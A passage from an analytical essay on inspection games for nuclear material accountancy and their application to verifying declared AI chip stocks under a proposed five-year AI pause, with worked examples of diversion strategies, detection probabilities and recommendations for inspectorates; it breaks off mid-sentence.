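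This gain comes entirely from the option to stop the diversion. A diverter who must reach the goal quantity by the end gains nothing by seeing x₁, because every loss pattern carries the same risk under the sum test.

A lower threshold makes such opportunities rarer but cannot remove them, because the first difference is sometimes low enough to make a late diversion almost safe. We can therefore calculate how strict an announced sum test must be to deter an operator only if the operator decides before seeing any balance. In practice, the operator takes the inventories and sees every difference.

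Separate tests of Stewart's adjusted differences do not have this weakness if the inspector fixes the thresholds in advance. The adjusted differences are independent, so a reassuring first result does not improve the operator's chance of passing the next test, and seeing every balance does not help the operator decide whether to continue. However, these tests are weak against protracted diversion.

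### More than two periods

Avenhaus and Zamir expected most of their results to extend to any number of periods. In each period, the inspector would compare the current difference with a critical value that depends on all the earlier differences, and the operator would give up the plan after a sufficiently large difference. If timing does not matter, they expected the inspector to use the sum test again, with no alarm before the last period. The static saddle point already supports this for a diverter who fixes the loss pattern in advance, but the rest remained a conjecture.

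Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, analyzed a game over n periods in which neither player can change plans partway through. The inspector first announces a complete test procedure, and the operator then chooses whether to divert and in what pattern. If the payoffs do not depend on when the game ends, only the overall values of α and β matter.

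Avenhaus and Okada also considered a game without a fixed end, in which the inspector's loss from a detected diversion grows exponentially with the time until detection, while the operator's loss shrinks. Under suitable assumptions, the inspector can then judge a test by the average number of periods before an alarm, with and without a diversion. Statisticians already used this measure for open-ended tests, but Avenhaus and Okada derived it from the players' payoffs. In this game, too, the operator cannot react to a suspicious balance.

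Other work on timely detection uses different games. *A sequential attribute sampling inspection game for item facilities* (2001) deals with stores of many identical items and expresses timeliness as a critical time to detection. In *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time* (Rothenstein and Zamir, 2002), the operator violates at some point in a continuous time interval, and the inspector's loss grows in proportion to the time until detection. *Playing for time* (2005) allows both missed violations and false alarms, makes the payoffs linear in the detection time, and finds equilibria in which the operator is certain to comply or certain to violate. These games are about when to inspect and do not involve a material loss that builds up across a series of correlated balances.

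## When should a diverter act if the inspector cannot check every period?

So far the inspector has examined every period, and the difficulty has been measurement error. An inspectorate may instead have accurate inspections but too few to cover every period. Dresher (1962) modelled this situation for the RAND Corporation in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*. His inspector can examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as products from an assembly line under a limit on military production, or seismic events under a nuclear test ban. Avenhaus and Krieger believe this was probably the first true inspection game in the open literature.

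### Dresher's game

The game has n periods and m inspections, with m smaller than n. The operator may commit at most one violation and can count the inspector's visits. An inspection in the same period as the violation always detects it and ends the game, but a later inspection finds nothing because the violation leaves no trace once its period is over. The game is zero-sum, and the inspector receives +1 for detecting a violation, −1 for missing one and 0 if the operator complies throughout.

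Let v(n, m) be the value of the game to the inspector when n periods and m inspections remain. If m is at least n, the inspector can cover every period, so the operator complies and the value is 0. If m is 0, the operator can violate safely and the value is −1. In all other cases, the choices in the current period lead to these payoffs for the inspector:

| | Operator complies now | Operator violates now |
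|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | v(n − 1, m − 1) | +1 |
| Inspector does not inspect | v(n − 1, m) | −1 |

This is a recursion because the value of each game depends on the values of shorter games. With two periods and one inspection, the left-hand column contains v(1, 0) = −1 and v(1, 1) = 0. If the inspector inspects in the first period with probability p, the expected payoff is −p when the operator complies in that period and p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 when the operator violates. The inspector makes these payoffs equal by choosing p = 1/3, which gives a value of −1/3. By the same calculation, the operator violates in the first period with probability 1/3.

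The inspector is twice as likely to use the inspection in the second period as in the first, because an operator who sees that the inspection has been used can then violate without risk. When both sides play this way, a violation succeeds with probability 4/9, the inspector detects one with probability 1/9, and the operator complies throughout with probability 4/9.

For longer games, von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, gives an explicit formula that also allows for a penalty b other than 1. Write C(n, i) for the number of ways to choose i periods out of n, and let

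s(n, m) = C(n, 0)bᵐ + C(n, 1)bᵐ⁻¹ + ... + C(n, m)

The value of the game and the probability of an inspection in the current period are then

v(n, m) = −C(n − 1, m) / s(n, m) and p = s(n − 1, m − 1) / s(n, m)

Dresher proved the formula for the value when b = 1. With five periods and two inspections, s(5, 2) = 1 + 5 + 10 = 16 and C(4, 2) = 6, so the value is −6/16, or −0.375. The inspector inspects in the first period with probability s(4, 1)/16 = 5/16. The recursion gives the same value. If the diverter waits in the first period, the remaining game has value v(4, 1) = −3/5 after an inspection and v(4, 2) = −3/11 without one, so the expected value is 5/16 × (−3/5) + 11/16 × (−3/11) = −6/16. If the diverter violates in the first period, the expected value is 5/16 − 11/16 = −6/16.

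After the first period, the inspector follows the same formula with the numbers that remain:

| Periods left | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection now, two inspections left | 31% | 36% | 43% | 100% |
| Chance of inspection now, one inspection left | – | 20% | 25% | 33% |

The operator violates in the first period with a probability of 14%. Over the whole game, the probability is 54% that a violation succeeds, 16% that the inspector detects one, and 30% that the operator complies throughout. If the operator knew in advance which two periods the inspector would choose, a violation in one of the other three would always succeed.

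### Announcing the probabilities

In 1966 Maschler changed the payoffs so that detecting a violation is also a loss for the inspector, though a smaller one than missing it. The loss from a detected violation is a, between 0 and 1. If the inspector keeps the plan secret, the inspection probabilities stay the same, because the inspector chooses them to make the operator indifferent, but the operator's probabilities change. With two periods, one inspection, b = 1 and a = 0.5, the operator violates in the first period with probability 2/3 instead of 1/3, and the inspector's expected payoff falls from −1/3 to −2/3.

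Maschler's inspector announces the probabilities and commits to them, for example by letting a roulette wheel decide in each period whether to inspect. Von Stengel shows that the inspector should announce the same probabilities as in the secret plan. The operator then violates only after the inspections have run out. In the two-period game, a violation occurs with probability 1/3, so the inspector's expected payoff returns to −1/3. With five periods and two inspections, the announcement raises that payoff from −0.77 to −0.375. The operator's expected payoff does not change in either case.

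In the earlier games, announcing the test in advance helped the inspector because of false alarms. This game has no false alarms, but announcing still helps because a detected violation hurts both players. The inspector must be able to prove that a random draw determines whether it inspects, since an inspector who expects compliance would rather save the inspection for later.

### Several violations

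In Dresher's game, the operator either commits a single violation or, in a second version, violates as often as possible. Von Stengel allows any number of violations, at most one per period, and lets their rewards differ. His example is a series of thefts of nuclear material in which the last theft is worth most because it completes the amount needed for a bomb. The operator keeps the reward for every successful violation, and the game ends when the inspector detects a violation. The penalty is b times the reward the operator was trying to obtain.

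Let r₁, r₂, ... be the rewards for the first successful violation, the second and so on. The operator's expected gain is

[r₁C(n − 1, m) + r₂C(n − 2, m) + ...] / s(n, m)

Suppose that there are again five periods and two inspections, that b = 1, and that all the material together is worth 1 to the operator. The formula gives these expected gains:

| Removals needed | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
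| Every removal worth the same | 0.375 | 0.281 | 0.208 |
| Only the last removal worth anything | 0.375 | 0.188 | 0.063 |

An operator who can remove the whole amount in one period should do so rather than spread the diversion over several. In this game an inspection detects a small removal as surely as a large one, so each additional removal adds a risk of being caught. With separate tests of noisy balances, the diverter gained by spreading the loss because measurement error could mask a small loss.

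The bottom row probably still overstates how well the operator does. In the model, the penalty is proportional to the reward at stake, so if the operator fails at a first step that carries no reward, the game ends without a penalty.

### What the inspector needs to know

The inspection probability p depends on the number of periods left, the number of inspections left and the penalty factor b. A harsher penalty lets the inspector hold inspections back for longer. With five periods and two inspections, the probability of an inspection in the first period is 40% if b = 0, 31% if b = 1 and 21% if b = 3. If b = 0, the inspector is equally likely to choose any pair of periods.

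The formula does not depend on the number of violations that the operator intends, their rewards, the inspector's own loss a, or whether a violation has already succeeded. The last point matters because the recursion assumes that both players learn after each period what the other did, whereas a real inspector learns nothing about a period without inspecting it.

In Dresher's game with one violation, this ignorance does not hurt the inspector. If the violation has already succeeded, nothing the inspector does can change the result, so the inspector can act as if the violation had not happened yet. Von Stengel proves that the same schedule remains optimal with several violations. He has no simple intuition for this and considers the algebra the best explanation so far.

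He also proves that the result requires the penalty to be proportional to the reward at stake. This assumption fails if, for example, an operator caught removing the last of four equal parts would also lose the other three. That operator has more to lose than one just starting, so the inspector's best probability depends on how much material the operator has already removed, which the inspector does not know.

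Less reliable inspections can change when the operator should violate. Suppose an inspection misses a violation with probability β. Avenhaus and Krieger show that, for a single violation, the inspector can use Dresher's solution with b replaced by the operator's average loss from violating in an inspected period, b(1 − β) − β, as long as this is positive. If it is negative, the operator gains on average from a violation even in an inspected period. The operator then always violates, choosing each period with equal probability, and the inspector also spreads the inspections evenly. With b = 1, this happens when β is greater than 1/2.

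### When a removal stays visible

In Dresher's game the inspector has only one chance to find a violation. An item removed from a stock, however, is still missing at the next inspection, so the operator may be sure of eventual detection and care only about how long it takes. Avenhaus and Krieger call such games "playing for time".

Harvey Diamond solved the basic case in 1982, in work that also applied to machines that may fail unnoticed between inspections. The operator removes the material at time s, measured in months from the start of the year. The inspector can make one surprise visit during the year, at time t, which reveals any earlier removal. A complete inventory at the end of the year always reveals a removal. Neither player knows the other's choice in advance, and the operator cannot see the visit when it takes place. The detection delay is t − s if the removal comes before the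 visit and 12 − s if it comes after. The operator wants a long delay and the inspector a short one.

The operator and the inspector must both choose their dates at random, because the other side could take advantage of a fixed date. An operator who knew the date of the visit would do best to remove material at the start of the year or just after the visit, while an inspector who knew the date of the removal would do best to visit just afterwards.

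To find the inspector's probabilities, let q(s) be the probability density of a visit at time s. If the operator waits slightly longer, the delay shrinks by the length of the wait. But there is also a chance, proportional to q(s), that the visit takes place during the wait, which means that only the final inventory will reveal the removal. This adds 12 − s months to the delay. The operator is indifferent if the two effects cancel:

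q(s)(12 − s) = 1, so q(s) = 1/(12 − s)

This density reaches a total probability of 1 at t\* = 12(1 − 1/e), or about 7.6 months, where e is about 2.718, so the inspector never visits after t\*. The operator does not act after t\* either, because delaying a removal further would only bring it closer to the final inventory.

A similar argument gives the operator's probabilities. Let P(t) be the probability that the removal has taken place by time t. If the inspector visits slightly later, the detection delay grows for every removal already made, but the visit also catches removals made in the extra interval, which would otherwise go undetected until the end of the year. These effects cancel if P(t) equals P′(t)(12 − t), where P′ is the rate at which P grows. The solution is P(t) = (12 − t\*)/(12 − t). At t = 0 this equals 1/e, so the operator acts on the first day with a probability of about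 37% and otherwise at a random date before t\*.

The expected delay is 12/e, or 4.4 months, compared with 12 months if the operator acts on the first day and the inspector does not visit. To choose the date, the inspector can draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and visit after 12(1 − e⁻ᵘ) months. A draw of 0.5 would put the visit at 4.7 months.

The expected delay is longer when visits and removals can happen only on a limited set of dates. Avenhaus and Krieger show that this delay falls towards 12/e as the number of possible dates grows.

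### If the operator can see the visit

*Playing for time*, by Avenhaus and Canty, deals with an operator who sees the visit and can react to it. This operator either acts on the first day or waits for the visit and acts immediately afterwards. If visits are perfectly reliable and the visit comes after t months, the first plan gives a detection delay of t months and the second a delay of 12 − t months. The inspector does best to visit after six months, which gives a delay of six months either way. A random date with the same average would give the same expected delay, so randomising no longer helps the inspector. The operator still randomises, acting on the first day with probability 1/2, because the inspector could shorten the delay by changing the visit date if the operator's plan were predictable.

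Diamond also solved the case of several secret visits. The inspector needs only one random number to fix all the dates, and each visit falls in its own separate part of the year. The expected delays compare as follows:

| Interim visits in the year | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret random dates | 4.4 months | 2.6 months | 1.8 months |
| Visits the operator can see | 6 months | 4 months | 3 months |

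With many visits, secrecy cuts the delay almost in half. Secrecy may be realistic for remote surveillance, but an operator will almost certainly notice inspectors at the plant. Avenhaus uses inspections over time to show how strongly the best strategy depends on the assumptions.

### False alarms

In both kinds of delay game, false alarms again make the payoffs non-zero-sum. They also make compliance slightly less attractive, because an honest operator risks a false alarm at the interim visit. Deterrence comes from the penalty for detection. Suppose the operator gains one unit for each month that a removal remains undetected, loses b on detection and loses h from a false alarm. The interim visit misses an earlier removal with probability β and causes a false alarm with probability α if nothing is missing. The final inventory is error-free.

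If the operator can see the visit, acting on the first day yields (1 − β)t + 12β − b, and acting just after the visit yields 12 − t − b − hα. The second plan includes the risk of a false alarm because nothing is missing when the inspector arrives. The inspector makes the two equal by visiting at

t = [12(1 − β) − hα] / (2 − β)

Waiting has become less attractive, so the inspector can visit earlier. But with β = 20%, α = 5% and h = 1, the visit is less than a day earlier than the previous date of about 5.3 months. The operator complies if b exceeds (12 + hα)/(2 − β), which is 6.7 with these numbers. The operator's loss from detection must therefore exceed the value of 6.7 months of undetected possession.

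If the visit is secret, both sides still randomise as long as the operator gains from diverting, but the probabilities depend on both players' losses from false alarms. With the same numbers, a penalty above 5.4 is enough to deter diversion, but up to 6.7 the inspector must choose the date at random and keep it secret. Avenhaus and Krieger show that above 6.7 a suitable fixed date also deters diversion, even if the operator knows it.

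The false alarms themselves thus change little. They matter mainly because a test that allows more of them also misses fewer removals. For example, suppose the test used on a visible visit detects half of all removals at α = 1%. If its errors follow a normal distribution, it detects 75% at α = 5%, and the penalty needed to deter diversion falls from 8.0 to 6.9.

In Dresher's two-period game, the direct effect is just as small. If detection is perfect, b = 1, and the loss h is measured in units of the gain from a successful violation, the inspector inspects in the first period with probability (1 + hα)/3 instead of 1/3. For secret visits, Avenhaus and Krieger report no general solution for two or more visits with false alarms, and they doubt that one is feasible for more than two.

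### Which game fits a stock of items?

The delay games fit better than Dresher's game if a missing item can still be noticed later. Dresher's game suits violations that are over once their period ends, such as a smuggler crossing a strait at night. It would also fit a stock if the operator could borrow items and return them before the next inspection. But if the items are not returned, Dresher's model overstates the operator's chance of escape, because it assumes that a removal between inspections can never be detected.

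The best time to divert also differs between the two families. In Dresher's game, the operator has a reason to wait because the inspector may run out of inspections. In the delay games, waiting leaves less time before the final inventory, so the operator acts at the start of the year or soon after, or immediately after a visible visit.

Games with a critical time fall between these extremes. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) defines the critical time as the interval within which the inspector must detect a violation. For nuclear material, a natural choice is the time a state needs to turn it into weapon components. In these games, a removal remains detectable, but detecting it after the critical time counts as failure.

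The delay games assume a single violation, so they determine when a diverter should start but not how to divide the goal quantity among several periods. Von Stengel's game allows several removals, but an inspection can detect each one only in the period when it occurs.

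## What do the models predict for a state removing chips year by year?

No published game model seems to cover a state that diverts AI chips from a declared stock. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) comes closest. It examines Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for a verified five-year pause in AI development. Under Plan A, each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training runs take place only in audited clusters. But the players in the paper's game are a leading country and a follower, rather than a diverter and an inspector. The predictions below therefore apply the nuclear models to chips, and nobody has tested them.

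A five-year pause with a count at the end of each year fits the models well. Each year is an inventory period, and the whole pause is the reference period. The models' predictions then depend on what the inspectors would count and how wrong the figures could be.

### What the proposals would declare and count

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying international AI agreements. Seven include a register of chip locations, seven include on-site inspectors, and six include tracking chip production. Only two include measures to detect illegal trade in chips.

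*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a full draft treaty. The treaty would cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, the Nvidia chips usually used as the unit of comparison, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each state would have 120 days to move such clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of the type, quantity and location of the chips, with serial numbers where available. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice of any transfer. Inspectors would track each new chip from the factory until it was installed. Broken and surplus chips would count as working chips until the treaty's technical body certified their destruction.

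Such a register supplies only the book inventory. Twenty updates in five years would create twenty inventory periods only if inspectors also physically counted the chips each time.

Other proposals rely on samples. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking the locations and owners of randomly chosen chips, from manufacture to destruction. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would add random audits to a register that records who is responsible for each chip. It argues that inspectors need not audit every chip, because a data centre for the largest training runs needs so many of them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a register in which a chip's owner and location must be updated at every sale. For chips that already exist, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled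 Guarantees* (2025) expects a census based on chip makers' records and any existing government registries.

National law may produce similar data. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised locations, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026).

### Where the errors enter the balance

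The balance equation for chips is the same as for plutonium, Z = I₀ + T − I₁. I₀ and I₁ are now the counts at the start and end of the year. T is the number of chips delivered or transferred in, minus those transferred out or destroyed. Each source of uncertainty affects a particular term:

| Source | Term | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled or incomplete count | I | Enters two neighbouring balances with opposite signs |
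| Delivery booked in the wrong year | T | Makes one balance too high and the next too low |
| Gaps in production and trade records | T | Varies from year to year, unless the same supplier keeps misreporting |
| Failures and scrapping estimated from a rate | T | Repeats every year if the rate is wrong |
| False claims that chips were scrapped | T | Hides a removal if the inspector accepts the claim |
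| Replicas in place of real chips | I | Hides a removal for as long as the replicas pass |
| Undeclared chips | None | Stay outside the balance, unless the state uses them to fill gaps in a count |

The nuclear models do not cover deception through false claims, replicas or undeclared chips. Avenhaus did not analyze how to verify the operator's data, a problem that researchers had studied only for a single inventory period as of 1982. Replicas are already a practical concern. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes how non-functional replica servers are used to pass compliance inspections while the real chips go elsewhere. An inspector who only counts boxes would miss this, and would also miss new chips being swapped for the same number of older ones.

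One smuggling allegation has the form of a material balance. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors after its founding in 2023, while Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of some 86,000 at its sites. With an opening inventory of zero, the inventory difference is about 50,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) equates the missing processors to about 111,000 H100s, but its model includes the possibility that none went to China. To settle the allegation, an inspector would need to know how many processors were in transit, in storage or legally resold, all of which are part of T.

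### How much a sample can tell

Suppose a state declares a million chips and 20,000 are missing. If the inspector can identify every chip beyond doubt, a random sample of 150 serial numbers from the register has a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. This supports the view that inspectors need not check every chip.

Spreading the removal over several years would not help the state in this case, because chips removed in one year can still be found missing in later inspections. If 4,000 disappear each year for five years and the inspector draws a new sample of 150 at the end of each year, the chance that none of the five samples includes a missing chip is about 1 in 9,000.

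The calculation assumes that a missing chip has no innocent explanation. Suppose instead that 1% of serial numbers fail to match for harmless reasons, such as a repair that replaced a circuit board or a chip that was moved to another rack. The inspector must then look for an excess over that 1%, which reintroduces measurement error. A sample of 2,500 chips gives an estimate for the whole stock with a standard deviation of about 2,000 chips. A constant mismatch rate has little effect on the balance, because its effects on the opening and closing counts cancel out.

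A full count of authenticated serial numbers would remove most of this noise, because the inspector could look for each missing chip by its number. Reliable delivery records would also remove most of the error in T. The declared stock would then resemble a store of nuclear material kept as countable items. The state's remaining options would be to falsely claim that missing chips had been scrapped, or to use chips it had never declared.

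A state can hide a removal from even a perfect count by falsely reporting the chips as scrapped. If it removes 4,000 chips this way and the inspector deducts them from the book inventory, the inventory difference is zero, and no test of the differences can detect the removal, whatever its threshold. Under the rule by Scher and colleagues on broken chips, a chip stays on the books until inspectors have seen it destroyed, so the state would have to present convincing fakes for destruction.

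### The chips that were never declared

The opening declaration would be uncertain too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data linking 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owning company. They think further work could trace many of the others, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for.

Some of these chips have probably been smuggled. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's computing power. Its median estimates of the number of physical chips smuggled are 169,000 for 2024 and 280,000 for 2025. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, put the 2024 figure at around 140,000, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The two estimates for 2024 are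 not independent, because Epoch AI modelled part of its calculation on the CNAS estimate.

Epoch AI combined two approaches to estimate chip smuggling. It added up publicly alleged diversions, which come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected cases. It also multiplied the estimated number of vendors on China's grey market, where selling these chips is legal, by the volume each sells. The largest uncertainty is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI assumes a median of about 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but its main text gives a range of 10% to 80% and a note gives 10% to 60%.

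Chips that never entered I₀ cannot show up as missing, so the inspector has to find them by other means, such as sales records, satellite images and informants. These hidden chips still affect the game, because a state with a hidden stock needs to take fewer chips from its declared stock.

### A five-year example

The following numbers are assumptions, since there is no declared national stock to measure them from. A state declares about a million chips. Each yearly count has a standard error of 2,000 chips, and each year's net flow has a standard error of 3,000. The errors are all independent. The state wants to remove 20,000 chips in five years, and the inspector accepts a 5% probability of a false alarm over the whole period. For now, the stock does not grow and the chips keep their value.

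A goal quantity of 20,000 chips is large enough to matter because, by Scher and colleagues' figures, 20,000 H100s could reach their proposed limit for a training run in about 14 hours. A state might also manage to hide that many. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could rule out secret facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state actively concealed them.

The first and last years each contribute 2,000² + 3,000², or 13 million, to the variance of the summed differences, and each middle year contributes 3,000², or 9 million. The total is 53 million, so the sum has a standard deviation of about 7,280 chips. The formula for M* divides the loss in the same proportions:

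| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the goal quantity | 25% | 17% | 17% | 17% | 25% |
| Chips removed | 4,900 | 3,400 | 3,400 | 3,400 | 4,900 |

The inspector raises an alarm if the five differences add up to more than about 12,000 chips. The detection probability is Φ(20,000/7,280 − 1.645) = Φ(1.10), or 86%.

As in the nuclear case, the models do not predict this pattern if the inspector has publicly committed to the sum test, because every pattern then carries the same 86% risk.

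A state might also prefer a single large removal. Avenhaus analysed this case for an inspector who must base the verdict on one weighted sum of the differences. In his solution, the diverter chooses the period at random, using the shares of M* as probabilities. Here the state would remove all 20,000 chips in the first year with a probability of 25%, in the second with 17%, and so on. The result does not extend to all tests. Simulations by Horsch in 1982 showed that without the restriction to a weighted sum, the best probabilities generally depend on α.

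The 86% detection probability depends heavily on the goal quantity. If the state already has 10,000 undeclared chips and needs only 10,000 more, it falls to 39%. For a goal of 1,000 chips it is 7%, barely above the false alarm rate, yet 1,000 H100s could reach the same training limit in about 12 days. With errors of this size, a chip balance protects only against large diversions.

### An error that repeats every year

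Inspectors might instead deduct a fixed percentage of the stock each year for broken and scrapped chips, without verifying each failure. Any error in that percentage would have the same direction every year. With a stock of a million chips, an error of 0.3 percentage points amounts to 3,000 chips a year.

Independent errors partly cancel over five years, so the yearly flow errors of 3,000 grow to only about 6,700 in the sum. A repeated error of 3,000 grows to 15,000. In the covariance matrix, it adds 9 million to every entry, which raises the variance of the sum from 53 million to 278 million. The effect depends strongly on how well the inspector knows the failure rate:

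| Repeated error, chips per year | 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share taken in the first and last years, each | 25% | 23% | 22% | 21% |
| Share taken in each middle year | 17% | 18% | 19% | 19% |
| Alarm threshold for the five-year sum | 12,000 | 14,500 | 20,300 | 27,400 |
| Detection probability | 86% | 73% | 49% | 33% |

In the right-hand column, the alarm threshold is higher than the amount the state wants to take. The state's best plan is to remove almost the same number of chips each year, because a steady loss is hard to tell from a failure rate that is slightly higher than expected. If the state removes 4,000 chips each year, the records look on average as if an extra 0.4% of the stock had failed.

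Better counting would do little to solve this problem. If the counts and delivery records were perfect but the inspector still estimated failures from the same uncertain rate, the detection probability would rise only from 33% to 38%. If inspectors instead certified every scrapped chip and left the counts as they were, the detection probability would return to 86%. On these assumptions, an inspectorate with a limited budget should pay for checks on scrapped chips before trying to perfect the yearly count.

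Avenhaus's solution for a single large removal also fails when the error repeats. If the state chooses the year at random in the proportions of M*, the sum test has a 33% chance of detecting the removal, but an inspector who adds up only the first three years has a 37% chance. Avenhaus derives the weights by finding where small changes to them don't affect the probability of detection. When detection is this unlikely, those weights need not be the best.

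### One verdict a year or one after five years

States that have complied, and their treaty partners, would like the inspector to confirm compliance every year. Avenhaus reported that states without nuclear weapons wanted the same. The inspector could provide this by testing each year's difference separately, treating that year's account as final, and never adding the differences up.

Each yearly test can have a false alarm probability of only about 1% if the overall probability across the five years is to stay at 5%. The standard deviation of one year's difference is about 4,120 chips, so the alarm threshold is about 9,600. A state that removes 4,000 chips in a year receives a clean statement 91% of the time. If it removes 4,000 in each of the five years, the chance of at least one alarm is about 37%, treating the yearly differences as independent. The five-year sum test has an 86% chance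 of detecting the same total loss.

The inspector can improve the separate tests without adding the years up. If each opening inventory is Stewart's weighted average of the book figure and the count, and the inspector also chooses the best thresholds, the detection probability rises to about 53%, still well below 86%. With the weighted average, the inspector no longer treats each year as closed, since part of an earlier loss carries over into later balances.

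An inspectorate might instead allow a false alarm probability of 5% each year. It would then detect the even loss with a probability of about 76%, but an honest state would face at least one false alarm in 23% of five-year periods. If the sum test were allowed the same 23% false alarm probability over five years, it would detect the loss with a probability of 98%.

The models predict that a state facing separate yearly verdicts will take a little every year, because a sudden removal of all 20,000 chips would exceed that year's threshold with a probability of over 99%. A state planning a slow diversion would probably also argue for closing the books every year. Honest states have good reasons to want the same thing, so the demand is not evidence of bad faith.

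The inspector can combine the two. If half of the 5% goes to the yearly tests and half to a test of the five-year sum, the test of the sum has at least a 78% chance of detecting the loss, whatever pattern the state chooses. The yearly tests still have a 99% chance of catching the removal of all 20,000 chips in a single year. Adding the yearly statements lowers the guaranteed probability of detection by at most eight percentage points. The inspectorate would have to say plainly in each statement that it excludes only a large loss in that year and that the five-year balance remains open. Otherwise, the inspectorate could raise an alarm about a period for which it had already issued five clean reports.

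Adding up the differences helps less when the failure rate is uncertain by 3,000 chips a year. Separate yearly tests then have about a 24% chance of detecting a loss spread evenly across the years, compared with 33% for the sum test. Neither procedure would do much to deter a state unless it had a great deal to lose.

The five-year sum also delays the inspector's verdict, a drawback these percentages don't measure. A state that takes 4,900 chips in the first year can use them for four years before that verdict.

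### Years without a full count

Inspectors might not complete a full count every year. This does not reduce the detection probability if the only verdict is based on the five-year sum, because the interim counts cancel in that sum.

Skipping a count does matter if the inspector gives a verdict after each one. Suppose the inspector makes a full count at the end of every year except the third. The balance for the third and fourth years then contains two years of flow errors and has a standard deviation of 5,100 chips instead of 4,120. If all four tests have the same false alarm probability, the state does best to take about 6,400 chips over those two years (about 3,200 a year) and about 4,500 in each of the other years. Treating the balances as independent, the chance of detection is about 45%, compared with 37% for five counts. It is higher because with fewer tests, each can have a lower threshold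 relative to its error.

The prediction changes if the full count is exact, as it nearly would be with authenticated serial numbers and certified destruction. The next count would then reveal any removal, however small, so the state can only delay detection, as in the delay games. If it knows the dates of the counts, it should take all the chips at once, immediately after the count that begins the longest gap. With no count at the end of the third year, chips removed on the first day of that year could go undetected for 24 months.

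Keeping the dates secret would shorten the delay. With only one full count during the five years and another at the end, Diamond's solution gives an expected delay of about 22 months if the date of the first count is secret, compared with 30 months if the state can see that count. But a secret count of a million chips is hardly feasible, so secrecy is more realistic for small samples or remote checks.

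A state therefore does better to remove chips slowly when inspectors judge each noisy balance separately, and suddenly when counts are exact but infrequent. If an agreement moved from estimates to authenticated serial numbers, the likely form of cheating should change too.

### What would test these predictions

The known smuggling cases offer little evidence either way. In the largest one, US prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to a front company, and that at least $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. According to Epoch AI, the scheme allegedly grew over time and switched to newer chips as they became available. But no inspector was closing regular balances on these chips, and the timing can reflect supply, demand and changes in export rules, so we can't infer from the growth or the rush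 in spring 2025 how a state would respond to a yearly count.

Testing whether separate yearly verdicts lead to slow removal would require the dates of removals from stocks under regular inspection, which court cases or later confessions could supply. The inventory differences would also help. If an honest state's errors are independent and the expected failure rate is right, its differences should vary around zero, with a negative correlation between neighbouring years. A long run of small positive differences could indicate either slow removal or an expected failure rate that was set too low.

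The exact shares of M* would be much harder to confirm. In the example without a repeated error, the state takes about 1,500 more chips in an end year than in a middle year, but a single year's inventory difference has a standard deviation of over 4,000. An observer using only inventory differences would need about 26 comparable diversions for the predicted contrast to reach two standard errors.

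Researchers could measure the size of the repeated error before any treaty exists. A cloud company could record every failed chip for several years, verify what happened to each one, and compare the yearly totals with the failure rate an inspector would have assumed. The 33% case would be the better guide if the gap had the same sign and size each year, and the 86% case would be if the gap changed at random. The company could also count an unchanged stock twice within a few days to see how much the two counts differ.

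An exercise could test the choice between yearly and five-year verdicts. One team would mark chips in a company's records as removed, in any pattern it chose, and another would try to detect the loss from the balances. If the first team knew which test it faced in some rounds but not in others, the results would show whether people spread the loss as the models predict. The exercise would not show how a government would behave when facing a real penalty.

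The models predict that removals will cluster just after exact counts with known dates. For years without a full count, the time between the last count and each removal would test this prediction. If removals instead followed deliveries of better chips or political crises, the inspection schedule would be a poor guide to their timing.

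## How does the prediction change when chips lose value and the stock grows?

The nuclear models count only the total removed. A kilogram of plutonium taken in the first year is as useful to a bomb maker as one taken in the last. But a chip's value depends on when it is taken, because faster chips keep arriving, chips in constant use break down, and a chip taken early can do more work before the agreement ends. The model can allow for this by weighting chips by the year they are taken. No published version seems to do this, so the results below extend Avenhaus's theorem.

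### The weighted pattern and its test

Let a chip removed in year t have weight wₜ, with w₁ = 1. The state's target is now an amount of useful computing power, C, measured in first-year chips. With **w** for the column of weights, the state must satisfy

**w**′**M** = C

The Lagrange argument from the unweighted case now gives Σ⁻¹**M** = λ**w**. The new condition fixes λ at C/(**w**′Σ**w**), so

M* = C · Σ**w** / (**w**′Σ**w**)

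The best test against M* has weights Σ⁻¹M* = λ**w**. The inspector therefore multiplies each year's inventory difference by that year's weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The detection probability is

1 − β = Φ(C/√(**w**′Σ**w**) − U(1 − α))

M* and the weighted-sum test still form a saddle point. Every pattern that reaches the target raises the mean of the weighted sum by C and does not change its variance, so the state gains nothing by deviating from M*. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test with the same α performs better against M*. The inspector needs to know the weights but not C. With equal weights, the formulas reduce to the earlier M* and the sum test.

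One safeguard disappears, however. With equal weights and independent measurement errors, no entry of M* could be negative. Now suppose each year's weight is r times that of the year before. The entry for a middle year then has the same sign as

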